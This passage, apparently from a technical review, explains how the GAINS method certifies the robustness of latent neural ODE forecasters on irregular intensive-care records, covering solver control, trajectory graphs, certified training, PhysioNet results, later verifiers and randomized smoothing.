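In the last case, the solver also rejects the step and tries again from the same time. The threshold for lengthening the step is α^(−p) because a step α times as long has an error estimate about α^p times as large, which would raise a score δ of α^(−p) to about 1, the most the solver accepts. With α = 2 and p = 5, the solver doubles its step only when δ is 1/32 or less.

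The controlled solver needs at most α times as many steps as an adaptive one, provided the adaptive one never changes its step size by more than a factor of α at once. Zeqiri and colleagues trained image classifiers with both solvers and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on either clean or attacked images.

GAINS also fixes the length of the first step. Solvers usually calculate it from the starting state, which involves a division that linear bounds approximate poorly, so GAINS uses an average length recorded during training. A minimum step size of 0.02 prevents the solver from shrinking its steps forever. If the solver rejects a step at that size, it stops checking the error and accepts all remaining steps. Zeqiri and colleagues report that this happened only early in training.

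### The trajectory graph

Three choices per step still allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences after ten steps. GAINS stores these sequences in a graph so that it doesn't have to follow each one separately. Each node has a time, a step size, and bounds on the state there, and each edge is a solver step that some allowed record might cause. If two sequences reach the same time with the same step size, GAINS merges them into one node and widens its bounds to cover both.

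Zeqiri and colleagues illustrate the graph with a first step of 1/2, α = 2 and a final time of 1. The equation dz/dt = −z reproduces the beginning of their illustration if the solver has a tolerance of 1/8 and compares Euler's method with Heun's, a second-order method. The two estimates then differ by h²z/2, so δ = 4h²z, p = 2 and the threshold for doubling is 1/4. In this example, the solver keeps the Euler estimate, and z₀ again lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

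| Node (time, step) | Limits on z | Limits on δ | Possible decisions | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.900 to 1.100 | accept, or reject and halve | (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.225 to 0.275 | accept, or accept and double | (1/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/2) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.675 to 0.825 | accept | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.169 to 0.206 | accept and double | (1/2, 1/2) |
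| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.450 to 0.619 | 0.450 to 0.619 | accept | end |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 0.338 to 0.413 | 0.084 to 0.103 | accept | end |
| End | 0.225 to 0.309 | – | – | – |

At the first node, δ may lie on either side of 1, so the solver accepts the step for some starting values and rejects it for others. GAINS therefore adds both successors. It then picks the unfinished node with the earliest time, or the one with the largest step if several share that time. Here, that node is (0, 1/4), where δ may lie on either side of 1/4, so the solver may or may not double its step. After this node the two examples differ, because the illustration by Zeqiri and colleagues keeps branching for longer.

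In the third row, the solver would keep its step of 1/2, but it shortens the step to 1/4 because only that much time remains. The fourth row leads to (1/2, 1/2), a node that already exists. The first path gave this node bounds of 0.45 to 0.55, and GAINS raises the upper bound to 0.619 to include the states that arrive from the fourth row.

The solver's real outputs cover only part of the final range. If z₀ is at most 1, the solver takes two steps of 1/2 and returns 0.25z₀. If z₀ is above 1, it takes steps of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and returns 0.281z₀. The output therefore jumps from 0.25 to 0.281 as z₀ passes 1. The graph also contains the sequence 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, which no starting value can produce, because rejecting the first step requires a z₀ above 1 and doubling at the second node requires a z₀ of at most 1. GAINS carries the whole range down both branches, so it does not rule out this sequence.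 The extra path does not widen the limits here, but in a large network such paths do, which makes still more decisions look possible.

### Merging linear bounds, and the cost

The linear version of GAINS builds the graph and then substitutes backwards from the end. A node with two successors receives two upper bounds on the output, u¹ and u², both in terms of the same state. The output may follow either path, so the verifier needs one linear expression that lies above both. GAINS rewrites their maximum as

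$$\max(u^1, u^2) = u^1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u^2 - u^1)$$

and bounds the ReLU as it would in any network. In the worked example, the upper bounds at the start are 0.25z₀ and 0.281z₀. Their difference is always positive, so the ReLU is stable and the merged bound is exactly 0.281z₀.

If the bounds cross, the ReLU is unstable. For example, if u¹ = 0.5z₀ and u² = 1 − 0.5z₀, the difference u² − u¹ = 1 − z₀ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and the ReLU's upper bound is the line 0.5(1 − z₀) + 0.05. Adding u¹ gives a constant 0.55, which equals u² at z₀ = 0.9 and u¹ at z₀ = 1.1, so no straight line could be a tighter upper bound. With more than two bounds, GAINS repeats the merge, and it treats lower bounds in the same way.

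Linear programming can instead be used to find the best merged bound, but it has to check every corner of the allowed region. For a state with 20 dimensions, that region has about a million corners. Certifying one input takes several hundred merges, in up to 512 dimensions. In tests on random bounds, Zeqiri and colleagues compared their shortcut with a linear program that checks only a sample of the corners. The linear program gave tighter bounds up to 75 dimensions but took around 100,000 times as long. Above 75 dimensions, the shortcut was faster and gave tighter bounds.

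The size of the graph follows from the permitted step sizes. Suppose the solver runs for a time T and its smallest step is h_min. Neighbouring step sizes differ by a factor of α, and for each step size there are at most T/h_min times at which the solver can stand. The number of nodes is therefore at most

$$V = \frac{T}{h_{\min}} \cdot \frac{\log T - \log h_{\min}}{\log \alpha},$$

which grows as T log T. A graph with V nodes has at most V(V − 1)/2 edges, and each edge is one solver step, so the number of steps to bound grows as T² log² T. With T = 1, h_min = 0.02 and α = 2, there are about 282 nodes and fewer than 40,000 edges. Without merging, 50 steps could form up to 3⁵⁰ sequences, or about 7 × 10²³.

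Zeqiri and colleagues report that the complexity falls from O(exp(d) + exp(T)) to O(d + T² log² T), where d is the dimension of the state. Merging nodes removes the exponential in T, and merging bounds through ReLUs removes the exponential in d. The formula leaves out the time needed to bound the network within each step, which also rises with d, so actual running time grows faster than the formula implies. The T² log² T term, however, overestimates the number of edges, because each node has at most three successors and a graph with V nodes therefore has at most 3V edges. Running time can still grow with the square of V when the verifier traces linear bounds from every node back to the start.

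### Attacks on the step sequence

Earlier verifiers for neural ODEs did not need such a graph because they left out the solver. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) bounds the exact solution of the equation. Zeqiri and colleagues note that this analysis handled nonlinear neural ODEs only with fewer than ten dimensions.

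For dz/dt = −z, the exact solution at time 1 is 0.368z₀, which lies between 0.331 and 0.405. The solver in the table never returns a value above 0.309, so a proof that the exact solution stays in this range would be correct, but the range would include none of the software's outputs. The tolerance of 1/8 exaggerates the gap, since a solver with realistic settings stays much closer to the exact solution, but an attacker looks for the record where the remaining difference matters most.

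Zeqiri and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can change the solver's steps. They attacked image classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using PGD to push the error score of the first or second step towards the nearest threshold. The attack succeeded if the solver took a different sequence of steps. With ε = 0.1, it succeeded on 98.9% of 1,000 test images after standard training and on 99.3% after adversarial training. Training with GAINS lowered the rate to between 65% and 73%.

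These rates measure how often the attack changes the step sequence, which can happen without changing the predicted digit. For nearly every image, some allowed change alters the steps, so a verifier's proof would be unsound if it assumed that altered images follow the same steps as the original. Zeqiri and colleagues report this attack only for MNIST.

### From a patient's readings to bounds on the forecast

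Suppose the model forecasts the invented patient's lactate at 11:00 from the eight rows recorded up to 5:00, with ε = 0.1. The encoder reads the rows in reverse order, starting at 5:00, where the heart rate of 115 becomes a range from 113 to 117. The encoder's initial state depends on six items that Zeqiri and colleagues keep out of the time series: sex, age, height, type of intensive-care unit, a coma score, and whether the patient is on a ventilator.

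Between two rows, the encoder takes a single Euler step as long as the gap:

$$s' = s + \Delta t \; g(s).$$

The first step covers the 20 minutes back to 4:40, where the lactate enters as a range from 3.3 to 3.7. The next covers the 40 minutes back to 4:00. The threat model fixes the times, so Δt is a fixed number. The solver does not estimate error or choose step sizes, so the encoder needs no trajectory graph and the verifier can treat it as a deep feedforward network. The network g contains 120 ReLUs, and the invented record has seven gaps. A record with 300 rows would require almost 36,000 ReLU evaluations before the decoder starts.

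At each row, a GRU update blends the old state with a candidate computed from the new reading. The blend multiplies uncertain quantities, which is a second source of slack in the bounds. Suppose one number in the old state is between 0.9 and 1.1, its candidate is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the gate gives the old value a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The true result is between 0.66 and 0.94, but interval arithmetic gives 0.56 to 1.08 because it lets the gate weight take different values in the two terms. The published layer sizes suggest that the update receives the state and the 35 variables but no observation mask.

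After the encoder processes the earliest row, Zeqiri and colleagues start the decoder from the mean of the distribution for z₀, rather than a random draw, during testing and verification. A certificate for the mean does not cover software that draws z₀ at random. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) could extend certification to that case. It trains variational autoencoders, the broader family of models with a random latent state that includes the latent ODE, by reducing the random case to a deterministic one that existing bounds can handle.

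The decoder uses the controlled solver and the trajectory graph to evolve z₀ from the start of the record to the forecast time, here 11 hours. A linear layer then converts the bounds on the 20-dimensional state into bounds on each of the 35 variables.

Suppose the laboratory measures a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L at 11:00 and the model had forecast 3.2 from the unaltered record. With the standard deviation of 2 mmol/L assumed earlier, the error is 0.40 standard deviations. Zeqiri and colleagues tolerate errors below 0.01 + 1.1 × 0.40 = 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.9 mmol/L. If the verifier's limits on the forecast are 3.12 and 3.35, the worst possible error is 0.88 mmol/L and the record is certified robust. With a lower limit of 3.05, the worst error would be 0.95 mmol/L and the result would be inconclusive. If the last row contains several variables, their errors are averaged. The verifier then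 uses the worst limit for every variable, even if no single record could produce them all.

### Training a model that a verifier can handle

Because the limits for a conventionally trained latent ODE are too wide to be useful, certified training makes the limits themselves part of what the model learns to improve. Zeqiri and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(1 - \omega_1 \frac{\epsilon'}{\epsilon_t}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} + \omega_1 \frac{\epsilon'}{\epsilon_t}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} + \omega_2\,\lVert u_{\text{out}} - l_{\text{out}}\rVert_1 .$$

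The first term is the ordinary error on the unaltered record. The second is the worst error that the output bounds allow, and the third penalises the distance between the bounds. The radius ε′ grows from 0 to its target ε_t, so the emphasis shifts gradually from accuracy to robustness. In the image experiments, ω₁ is 2/3. The weights on the ordinary and worst-case errors are therefore 2/3 and 1/3 halfway through the increase, and 1/3 and 2/3 at the end.

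Building the whole trajectory graph for every record would make training too slow, so GAINS samples a few step sequences from it and uses interval bounds, which take less computation than linear ones. When the solver could make several decisions, the training algorithm picks one at random and saves the branching point in case it needs another sequence. Early in training, it favours decisions close to those for the unaltered record. Later, it chooses almost evenly among the possible decisions, so that the model also learns to keep the bounds narrow on less likely paths.

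For the hospital data, the algorithm samples only one sequence per record during training. An altered record could follow another sequence and have a larger error, so the training loss is not an upper bound on the worst case. This does not weaken the certificates, because the verifier later uses the complete graph, but sampling more sequences may make the model more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, raising the number of sampled sequences from one to four increased certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 57.8% to 62.2%, though results also varied by up to three percentage points between runs.

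Approximation errors accumulate exponentially over the many steps of a time series, and Zeqiri and colleagues found that growing ε′ slowly was not enough to keep training stable. They therefore added a second schedule, which limits the share of the series that carries any perturbation. Initially, only the first tenth of the rows have ranges, and the rest are exact numbers. The share rises in stages and reaches the whole series after 55 of the 120 passes through the training data, while ε′ reaches its target after 65. Starting with the earliest rows probably makes training easier, because the backward encoder reads them last and their ranges pass through fewer updates.

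### Verifiers since GAINS

Most later work on neural ODEs again bounds the exact equation. In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) compute intervals using a function g(x, x̂) that rises with its first argument, falls with its second, and equals the network's rate of change when the two are the same. This function defines a system with twice as many dimensions, which tracks the lower and upper limits together. Solving that system numerically once bounds every state reachable from the starting set, without following the set itself through the network.

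Slides from 2025 on the same method compare it with two established tools, CORA and NNV2.0, which use more flexible shapes than intervals. On a two-dimensional spiral, the new method was about 30 times as fast as CORA and 26 times as fast as NNV2.0, but its bounds were much looser, scoring 24.59 against 1.61 for CORA and 1.71 for NNV2.0 (lower is tighter). On a five-dimensional system the difference was smaller, and for some pairs of variables the method beat NNV2.0. Sayed and colleagues recommend it for high-dimensional problems, but they tested it on systems with at most five dimensions.

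Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, bounds the difference between a neural ODE and the corresponding residual block, a common network component that adds a function of its input to the input itself. Such a block is the same as one Euler step of length 1, so the bound connects the exact equation to a computed answer. If a verifier proves output limits for either one and enlarges them by this bound, the enlarged limits also hold for the other. So far this applies to a single block, whereas a decoder takes many steps of varying length.

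Sayed also plans a verifier that splits the starting set whenever the bounds are too wide, and notes that existing neural ODE tools treat the set as a whole. Splitting should also suit GAINS. In the worked example, splitting the range of z₀ at 1 would leave each part with only one step sequence and remove the impossible path.

Two other papers apply certified training to general dynamical systems. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines network verification with Taylor models, which enclose a solution in a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Its bounds are differentiable, so robot designers can train a model and its controller to be verifiable. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) designs the network so that two ordinary evaluations bound its output,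 and trains it directly for tight bounds. Either method might reduce the computation needed to certify a decoder, but neither paper works with irregular patient records.

In *DeNOTS*, Kuleshov, Romanenkova and colleagues (2024) make a continuous-time model for irregular time series more expressive by integrating it over a longer time, and they prove that it stays stable. Their robustness bounds concern the model's expected error and do not certify individual records. Longer integration would also make such a model harder to analyze with GAINS, whose computation grows roughly with the square of the integration time.

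For recurrent networks without an ODE, a verifier lays out one copy of the network per row. It can therefore handle records of different lengths in principle, though each extra row adds computation and slack. In an LSTM, much of the slack comes from products of a gate and a state, σ(x)·tanh(y), the same difficulty as in the GRU blend. Each product forms a curved surface that the verifier has to enclose between two planes. An earlier tool, Prover, fits each plane separately to sampled points and shifts it if it cuts through the surface. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fit both planes together and minimise a combination of the gap between them and their tilt. They report certifying more inputs than earlier tools in image, speech and sentiment tasks.

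*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits individual neurons instead. An error in an early row passes through every later one, so the method ranks the unstable neurons by their influence on the output and splits the most influential ones, working from early rows to late. In the paper's illustration, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival could reach 0.21, so the proof fails. After one early neuron is split at zero, the correct class wins in both cases, by 0.23 to 0.19 and by 0.27 to 0.17. The method certified more inputs in tests on images and pen strokes, but the networks tested had no gates. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses sets called hybrid zonotopes, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*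 (2025) bounds how fast the output can change with the input.

Attention models are even harder to bound because the score for two readings is a product of two vectors that both depend on uncertain inputs, and the model then uses exponentials and a division to turn scores into weights. Verifiers for transformers exist, and *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends splitting to functions other than the ReLU. However, no published verifier appears to cover an attention model that reads irregular clinical series. For MIRA, a verifier would have to bound the attention layers and the neural ODE that follows them, including its solver.

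## What certified testing found on intensive-care data

Zeqiri and colleagues tested GAINS on their 8,000 stays from PhysioNet 2012, using 7,200 for training, 400 for choosing between versions of a model, and 400 for testing. With times rounded to three minutes, a 48-hour record has at most 961 rows.

Each model forecasts the last row of a record from data that ends 6, 12 or 24 hours earlier. If that row is at 47:00, the 6-hour model receives everything up to 41:00 and the 24-hour model everything up to 23:00. The error is the average absolute difference between forecast and measurement, over the variables measured in that row. Zeqiri and colleagues do not break the results down by variable. Monitors produce readings far more often than laboratories do, so the results probably describe forecasts of heart rate or blood pressure better than forecasts of lactate.

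For each of the three gaps, they trained one model in the standard way and two with certified training, at target radii of 0.1 and 0.2. They ran each setup with three random seeds, giving 27 models. They attacked every model with 200 steps of PGD, each moving a reading by 0.025 standard deviations, and then ran the verifier on the same records.

### How much the error may rise

Zeqiri and colleagues call their tolerance for forecasts ν-δ-robustness. A forecast meets it if

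$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{MAE}(x') \;<\; (1+\nu)\,\mathrm{MAE}(x) + \delta,$$

where MAE(x) is the clean error, meaning the mean absolute error on the unaltered record x, and the left side is the worst error on any allowed record x′. They set ν to 0.1 and δ to 0.01, so the standard 6-hour model's average error of 0.474 may rise by 0.057 standard deviations, to 0.531. Without δ, a perfect forecast would have a threshold of zero and could never pass.

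The allowance grows with the clean error. A forecast that is off by 0.1 can worsen by up to 0.02 and still pass, while one off by 1.5 can worsen by up to 0.16. The formula also uses the true final measurement, so whether a forecast passes can't be determined until staff have taken that measurement. The verifier's bounds on the forecast are available beforehand.

This test is strict for any model that closely tracks a patient's readings. The simplest forecaster repeats each variable's last reading, so if an attacker moves every reading by ε in the harmful direction, its error rises by exactly ε. At ε = 0.1 this forecaster passes only when its clean error is above 0.9, and at ε = 0.2 only when it is above 1.9. Few people would call it fragile, yet it would fail for most patients whose forecasts were at all accurate. A model can pass at these radii only if its forecasts move much less than the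 readings do.

### Results at 6 and 24 hours

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of test records on which the attack failed, and the second is the percentage that the verifier certified. All figures are averages over the three seeds.

| Gap | Training | Clean error | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 h | Standard | 0.474 | 54.3 / 0.0 | 13.7 / 0.0 | 2.3 / 0.0 |
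| 6 h | Certified, radius 0.1 | 0.511 | 97.7 / 93.0 | 77.0 / 60.4 | 42.0 / 24.2 |
| 6 h | Certified, radius 0.2 | 0.576 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 96.4 / 93.1 | 80.1 / 70.5 |
| 24 h | Standard | 0.512 | 69.7 / 0.0 | 23.6 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 0.0 |
| 24 h | Certified, radius 0.1 | 0.515 | 97.9 / 96.2 | 78.3 / 68.0 | 32.6 / 22.7 |
| 24 h | Certified, radius 0.2 | 0.537 | 99.7 / 99.1 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 59.8 / 50.5 |

With ε = 0.10 and a 6-hour gap, the standard model resisted the attack on 13.7% of the records, and the verifier certified none of them. The model with certified training at 0.2 resisted it on 96.4%, and the verifier certified 93.1%.

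The zeros for the standard models are failures of the verifier. In the notes to their code, Zeqiri and colleagues say they expect certification of these models to fail because of overflow, meaning that the limits exceed the largest number the software can store. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, that number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The interval in the earlier Euler example, which widened by half at every step, would pass it after about 220 steps. Limits that wide do not constrain the forecast, so the 13.7% of records that resisted the attack remain undecided.

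### The undecided records

Certified training leaves far fewer undecided cases, but some remain. At ε = 0.20, the 6-hour model trained at 0.2 resisted the PGD attack on 80.1% of records, and the verifier certified 70.5%. In a test set of 400, that is about 80 records for which PGD found a damaging change, 282 certified, and 38 undecided. The undecided share for this model grows from 0.2% at ε = 0.05 to 3.3% at 0.10 and 9.6% at 0.20, because wider input ranges loosen the bounds.

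A record that a verifier leaves undecided may well be robust. In *TNODEV*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) describe a verifier for neural ODEs that returns one of three verdicts: safe, falsified or unknown. It first searches a sample of inputs for a counterexample, then bounds the output and splits the input set in two wherever the bounds are too wide. On a 12-dimensional control problem, they tried three rules for choosing where to split. The verifier proved the safety property after 63 rounds with one rule and after 2,037 with another. With the third, it reached its limit of 5,000 rounds without verifying any part of the input set. The other two runs had shown that the property was true, so the "unknown" verdict was the result of a poor splitting rule.

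An image experiment with TNODEV also shows that a verifier can fail to certify robust inputs. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, an older verifier, NNV 2.0, proved 49 of 50 images robust, while TNODEV, run without splitting, proved 29. At least 20 of the 21 images that TNODEV failed to certify were therefore robust. GAINS's results also depend on its bounding method. On Fashion-MNIST, it certified more images when it combined interval and linear bounds than when it used either alone.

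A better attack might break other undecided records. Zeqiri and colleagues used only PGD on the hospital data, and Huang and colleagues' work on misleading gradients is a good reason to add an attack that doesn't use gradients. This matters most for the standard models, which have no robustness proofs. For the model trained at 0.2, no attack within the threat model can push the 96.4% at ε = 0.10 below 93.1%, provided the verifier is sound.

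### Variation between training runs

The 70.5% average has a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points across the three seeds, as runs of roughly 50%, 74% and 87% would give. Random selection of the 400 test patients would account for only about 2 points, so nearly all of the spread comes from training. A hospital that trained its own copy could not assume that the published average applied to it and would have to run the verifier on that copy.

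The instability occurs mostly at the 6-hour gap. For the models trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.10, the standard deviation of the certified share is 10.9 points at 6 hours, 1.5 at 12 hours and 1.6 at 24 hours. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well. Zeqiri and colleagues note in a footnote that they trained some models with a fourth seed, but they don't say why. If that seed replaced a failed run, the real spread would be wider than reported.

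### The cost in accuracy

Certified training made the forecasts worse on unaltered records, especially at 6 hours. At that length, the average clean error rose from 0.474 to 0.511 with a training radius of 0.1 and to 0.576 with a radius of 0.2, an increase of more than 20% at the larger radius. At 24 hours, it rose from 0.512 to 0.515 with the smaller radius and to 0.537 with the larger one, an increase of about 5% at the larger radius. At 12 hours, the larger radius raised it from 0.499 to 0.529, or about 6%.

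With standard training, 18 more hours of data reduce the error from 0.512 to 0.474. With certified training at the larger radius, 0.2, the extra data increase the error from 0.537 to 0.576. The models with and without the extra data forecast the same final row, so a user who wanted the larger radius would get better forecasts on average by discarding the most recent 18 hours of readings.

Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that input length is the cause, because a 6-hour model receives more rows and so more approximation error builds up in its encoder. Rows are at least three minutes apart, so a full record could contribute up to 841 rows at a 6-hour gap and 481 at a 24-hour gap.

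There is also a simpler reason to expect certified training to reduce performance more at 6 hours. It teaches the model to respond weakly to its readings, and readings from six hours ago are more useful for a forecast than readings from a day ago, so weakening the response to them does more harm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a 6-hour model could in principle ignore the extra rows and match the 24-hour model's 0.537. That it didn't, together with the wide spread between seeds, suggests that training went less well on the longer inputs. Thinning the 6-hour records to the length of the 24-hour ones would help separate the two causes, but nobody seems to have tried it.

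Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Zeqiri and colleagues list it as 0.0001 for standard training and 1 for certified training on the hospital data, though the second value may be a misprint. If it is right, some of the lost accuracy and some of the added robustness could come from smaller weights, which also make a network less sensitive to its input. The effect on accuracy was probably modest, because the 24-hour model trained at 0.1 lost only 0.003, presumably with the same weight decay.

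### Each model against its own error

The thresholds in this test differ between models because each forecast's error has to stay close to its error on the clean record. At 6 hours, the standard model's average threshold is 0.531. The model with certified training at 0.2 already exceeds that on clean records, with an average error of 0.576, but its own threshold is 0.644.

These averages only illustrate the problem, because Zeqiri and colleagues test each patient separately, and the certified model may well be more accurate for some patients. But even for a single patient, the more accurate forecast can fail the test while the less accurate one passes. Suppose the invented patient's lactate at 11:00 turns out to be 4.0 mmol/L, and one standard deviation is again 2 mmol/L. The standard model forecasts 3.4, an error of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.68. An attack lowers the forecast to 3.3, which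 raises the error to 0.7, so the forecast fails. The certified model forecasts 3.1, an error of 0.9 with a threshold of 1.01. The verifier proves that no allowed change can lower this forecast below 3.0, so the error stays within 1.0 and the forecast passes.

At the extreme, a model that predicted the training average for every patient would be robust for every record at any ε, because its output would never change. For a normally distributed variable, its average error would be about 0.80 standard deviations. The certified 6-hour model's error of 0.576 is clearly better, but it is about a third of the way from the standard model's error to that of the constant forecast. This comparison is rough because real variables are often skewed and Zeqiri and colleagues do not report the error of a constant forecast.

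Among the three models trained at 0.2, those with a higher clean error also had a higher share of certified forecasts. The 12-hour model had the lowest error (0.529), and the verifier certified 38.5% of its forecasts at ε = 0.20. The 24-hour model had an error of 0.537 with 50.5% certified, and the 6-hour model had an error of 0.576 with 70.5% certified. The models are too few and too different in their inputs to establish a trend, but this order would be expected if part of the certified robustness came from forecasts that respond less and from the larger allowance that comes with a larger error.

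The objection is much weaker at 24 hours. The certified model's average error of 0.537 is well below the standard model's threshold of 0.573, and it has proofs for 89.4% of records at ε = 0.10. Comparing the two models' worst-case errors, or holding both models to one fixed tolerance, would settle the matter directly at 6 hours. Zeqiri and colleagues report neither, so for many patients the standard model's error under attack may be no larger than the certified model's proven limit.

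### Comparison with adversarial training

Zeqiri and colleagues included adversarial training in their comparison of image classifiers built around a neural ODE, but they did not train a latent ODE adversarially on the hospital data. The table gives percentages of the first 1,000 test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the training radius in brackets. Here ε is a fraction of the full range of pixel brightness, so it cannot be compared with ε for patient records.

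| Training | Clean accuracy | Resisted attack, ε = 0.10 | Certified, ε = 0.10 | Resisted attack, ε = 0.20 | Certified, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (0.11) | 99.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| Certified (0.11) | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 21.4 | 0.2 |
| Certified (0.22) | 91.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 79.7 |

At ε = 0.10, adversarial training gave higher accuracy than certified training on both clean and attacked images, but none of its 95.4% accuracy under attack was proven. Certified training at ε = 0.11 was about four points less accurate on both, but guaranteed at least 89.0% accuracy. Whether the guarantee is worth the lower accuracy depends on how far one trusts PGD as a test of robustness. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.10. Adversarial training had higher accuracy under attack (70.2% versus 65.7%), but the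 verifier certified none of that model's answers, compared with 62.5% for the model with certified training.

The protection from certified training dropped quickly beyond the training radius. At ε = 0.20, the model trained at 0.11 resisted the attack on only 21.4% of images, far fewer than the model adversarially trained at the same radius. The hospital models weakened more gradually. The 6-hour model trained at 0.1 still resisted the attack on 42.0% of records at ε = 0.20.

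If the image results carry over, an adversarially trained latent ODE might forecast more accurately than the certified one and resist PGD about as well, but its robustness would not be proven. The hospital results cannot confirm this because they compare certified training only with undefended training, which makes the gain in empirical robustness look as large as possible.

The provable radius can shrink quickly on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Zeqiri and colleagues trained and tested at a radius of ε = 0.001, a hundredth of the smallest they used for MNIST. The model classified 60.8% of clean images correctly, and the verifier certified 57.1%.

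### Later work on medical data

No other group seems to have repeated the PhysioNet experiment or published certified results for another model for irregular patient records. Sayed and colleagues did not include GAINS in their comparison of neural ODE verifiers, and they tested their own verifier on small dynamical systems and digits.

Researchers have also verified networks for other medical tasks. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes one that sets antibiotic doses from the drug's concentration, the patient's temperature and the white blood cell count. It proves that these doses never raise the concentration above the safe range, however long treatment lasts. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than a bound on forecast error, but it applies to a simplified model of the patient, and the network was trained on synthetic data.

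Before GAINS, *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) described formal checks on a network that predicts blood glucose. The network had eight neurons in each of its first two layers, partly to keep verification manageable. Its data came from 30 simulated patients. Neither project had to handle the missing entries or unevenly timed measurements found in real records.

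The evidence that a useful forecaster of irregular hospital data can also be provably robust therefore comes from one study of one model design on one data set. Zeqiri and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so another group could test the standard and certified models at the same fixed tolerance, or use gradient-free attacks on both, without training any models first.

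## Certificates from random noise and other distance measures

Bound propagation follows every operation in a network, so GAINS had to replace the latent ODE's adaptive solver. Randomized smoothing instead runs the model on many noisy copies of a record and takes a majority vote. Its proof depends only on the noise and the votes, so it works with any classifier, including one with an adaptive solver or attention layers.

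### From a vote to a radius

The developer first trains a classifier on records with random noise added to the readings. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a new patient, the software draws many noisy copies of the record, classifies each one and returns the class with the most votes. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy votes for the winning class. With two classes, no change to the record with an ℓ2 size below

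$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, credit Cohen and colleagues with proving that this type of ℓ2 guarantee is tight.

The formula works because changing a record by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap. At worst, the winning class's share of the votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of size 0.3 leaves the winning class with at least 75% of the votes. Its share cannot fall to 50% until the change reaches size 0.64, which is the certified radius.

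An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 allows a single reading to change by 0.64 standard deviations, or about 13 beats per minute with the spread assumed for the invented patient. A change spread evenly over 400 measurements can move each by only 0.64/√400 = 0.032 standard deviations, less than one beat per minute. Changing all 400 measurements by 0.1, the ℓ∞ limit used for the intensive-care certificates, would produce a total change with an ℓ2 size of 2.0, more than three times the radius.

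The software must estimate p from a finite number of votes. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, p is at least 0.867 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.993, so at σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.23. A radius of 2.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous copies. Raising σ to 2 would lower the p required for that radius to 0.84, but the noise on each heart rate would then have a standard deviation of 40 beats per minute.

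The guarantee is statistical, so for any given record there is up to a 0.1% chance that unlucky sampling produces a radius that is too large. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model, so a hospital would have to run the model 1,000 times for each prediction.

A forecast is a number, so the noisy copies cannot vote on a class. For numerical outputs, *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) reports the median over the noisy copies. After a change of ℓ2 size r to the input, the new median stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original outputs. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.32, these are the 26th and 74th percentiles. Suppose they are 3.14 and 3.31 mmol/L for the invented patient's lactate forecast at 11:00. If the laboratory then measures 4.0, the error is at most 0.86, within the tolerance of 0.9 from the earlier example. The paper applies this method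 to anomaly scores, and nobody seems to have applied it to a latent ODE on patient data.

### Adding noise to a record with gaps

The size of the certificate depends on whether the software adds noise before or after it fills the gaps. Suppose forward imputation copies one laboratory result into ten hourly cells, and an error moves that result by 0.2 standard deviations. If the software adds noise after imputation, the error changes all ten cells and has a combined size of 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, nearly the full radius of 0.64. If it adds noise first, the same error has size 0.2. This order is valid because, as Liu and colleagues note, smoothing allows any processing after the noise.

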